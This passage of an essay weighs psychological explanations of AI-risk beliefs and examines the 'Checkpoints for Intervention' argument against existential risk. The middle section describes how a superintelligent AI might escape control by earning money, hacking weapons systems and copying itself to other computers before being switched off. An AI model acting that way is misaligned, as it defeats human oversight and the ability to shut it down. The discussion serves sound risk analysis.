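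In *Are you just pessimistic?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the charge that they are gloomy by temperament. They say they are more optimistic than the average person about nuclear power, biotechnology and many other technologies, and probably less worried than most about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. If so, general pessimism doesn't explain their views on AI well. But this is their own description of themselves, and they also call themselves "realists", a label almost anyone would choose. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". A failed forecast is better evidence of a pessimistic bias than a stranger's impression of his character, but it is only one forecast. The reviewer adds that even a "serial doom-monger" can be right.

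Temperament is also a poor explanation when someone changes their mind. Samuel reports that Yudkowsky first wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligence, and became alarmed after studying AI more closely. Bengio used to think human-level AI was decades to centuries away. After seeing what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do, he was 90% confident it would take 5 to 20 years. His temperament may have influenced his reaction, but it probably didn't change much in those few months, whereas the available AI systems had changed a lot.

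When a listener has only someone's word to go on, that person's incentives can justify discounting it more than their temperament does. A spokesperson whose job depends on reassuring the public may say that a product is safe whether or not it is, and outsiders can often find out who pays the spokesperson. But it isn't always clear whether incentives favor exaggerating or downplaying risk. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* notes that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said that AI could cause human extinction. Ng explains such statements by arguing that fear helps these companies. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of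 using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks.

Swoboda and colleagues also examined the idea that talk of extinction attracts investment, and found no evidence that either caused the other. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while such talk was becoming common, but they think it more likely that ChatGPT increased both. It is better to treat a claim about motives this way, as a claim about cause and effect that people can check.

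Both sides usually have financial motives. A commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argued that Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger motive to believe in the danger than the AI company's founders have to deny it, because the founders could use their technical skills to work on safety, while Yudkowsky and Soares depend on donors who are afraid of AI. *Why smart people make weak arguments* similarly describes both AI companies that profit from hype and critics whose livelihoods AI threatens. An income that depends on a belief may help explain why someone keeps the belief, but is less likely to explain why they adopted it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, so his warnings can't have been a way to keep his job there.

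Group loyalty is the hardest of the three to recognize from outside, because people also have good reasons to agree with those they trust. In the adversarial collaboration, participants expected to change their estimates most if people they already trusted changed theirs. That could be loyalty or sensible deference to people who know more. One way to tell would be to show participants a trusted person's new reasons without naming the person, and see whether they still changed their minds.

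### Examining an argument without its author

Swoboda and colleagues wanted to assess popular arguments against AI existential risk without making the dispute about the people who use them. They collected public statements, rewrote the reasoning as numbered premises, and said that it was of little or no relevance who had put it forward. One of the results, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, goes roughly as follows:

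1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, fully automate the economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and become unable to switch it off.
2. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. Therefore, people can prevent the catastrophe.

The psychologist Steven Pinker and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, have both offered versions of this argument. In 2016, Schmidt suggested that if an AI tried to wipe people out, they would notice and turn off the computers. By 2023, he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, mainly because people might misuse it. Readers can judge whether the argument's premises are true without knowing why he changed his mind.

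Swoboda and colleagues think the argument fails for every checkpoint after someone builds a superintelligence. By definition, such a system would greatly exceed humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including planning and persuasion. It might earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. It could then pass the later checkpoints without human permission.

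This reply is strongest if AI leaps from harmless to vastly superhuman, and weaker if companies first build systems clever enough to cause serious trouble but not to hide it, because people could then intervene in time. The list of things a superintelligence could do is also a prediction, and a sceptic can question each item. For instance, skill at hacking wouldn't by itself replace the workers who maintain power stations.

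The most promising checkpoint is the decision whether to build a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues say that stopping at this point would require people to recognize that they were about to build something dangerous, and then to cooperate. Both are doubtful. AI models have developed new abilities unexpectedly, and researchers' tools for looking inside the models can produce plausible but misleading explanations. No leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for in 2023. That is some evidence that companies would not cooperate, but they might if they had clear evidence of an immediate danger.

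There is also a gap between the conclusion and a low p(doom). Being able to prevent a catastrophe is different from preventing it. Suppose each of the five checkpoints has a 50% chance of stopping the AI. If they work independently, the chance that it gets past all five is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

But suppose there is a 30% chance that people fail to recognize the danger, and that none of the checkpoints works if they don't. The chance is then

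0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 32%.

The two sides should argue about whether one mistake would defeat all five checkpoints, as these invented numbers illustrate. Five checkpoints are very reassuring if they would fail for different reasons, and much less so otherwise. An anxious reader and a cheerful one can agree on this, though they might guess different probabilities.

Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, so a suspicious reader might say he has a motive to find fault with arguments against AI risk. That could be a reason to check whether the paper states those arguments fairly and to look for better versions of them, but it doesn't show that any of them is correct, for example that a superintelligence would be easy to switch off.

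### What psychology can still do

Knowing how a belief might have gone wrong can help people decide what to check. Bengio lists the assumptions that once reassured him: human-level AI was very far away, existing systems were too incompetent to be a threat, and future ones would be too different for anyone to design safety measures yet. People who suspect they are avoiding thoughts of the risk could write down their own reassuring assumptions and ask which they have checked recently. Those who suspect they are too gloomy could ask a well-informed sceptic for the strongest reasons to expect humanity to survive. Bengio encourages people with strong views on either side, including himself, to examine the emotions behind their certainty. Examining oneself is safer than diagnosing opponents, because people know more about their own reasons, though the bias blind spot limits how much they will find.

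People can also cite biases that have good evidence behind them. In *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch gives an overview of biases that he thought would impair judgments about AI risk. He chose ones that had replicated well, because many famous psychology experiments had failed to replicate. A list like this is most useful if people go through it before they know whose estimate they are correcting, because otherwise they can pick whichever bias fits their opponent.

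Psychology can also help people communicate about AI risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* examines why prominent warnings about extinction haven't mobilized the public, and concludes that talking directly about extinction may not be the best strategy. That advice could be right whether the risk is large or small. The paper's explanation for the public's inaction is less certain, because some people may have understood the warnings and found them unconvincing.

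Finally, people who are distressed about AI may need help whether or not they are right. Valentine describes trying to explain to a facilitator at a retreat, around 2015, that humanity was ignoring its real problems. The facilitator said that he didn't understand everything Valentine was saying, but that Valentine seemed upset, and offered him a hug. Valentine started crying and felt better afterwards, though neither had learned anything new about existential risk.
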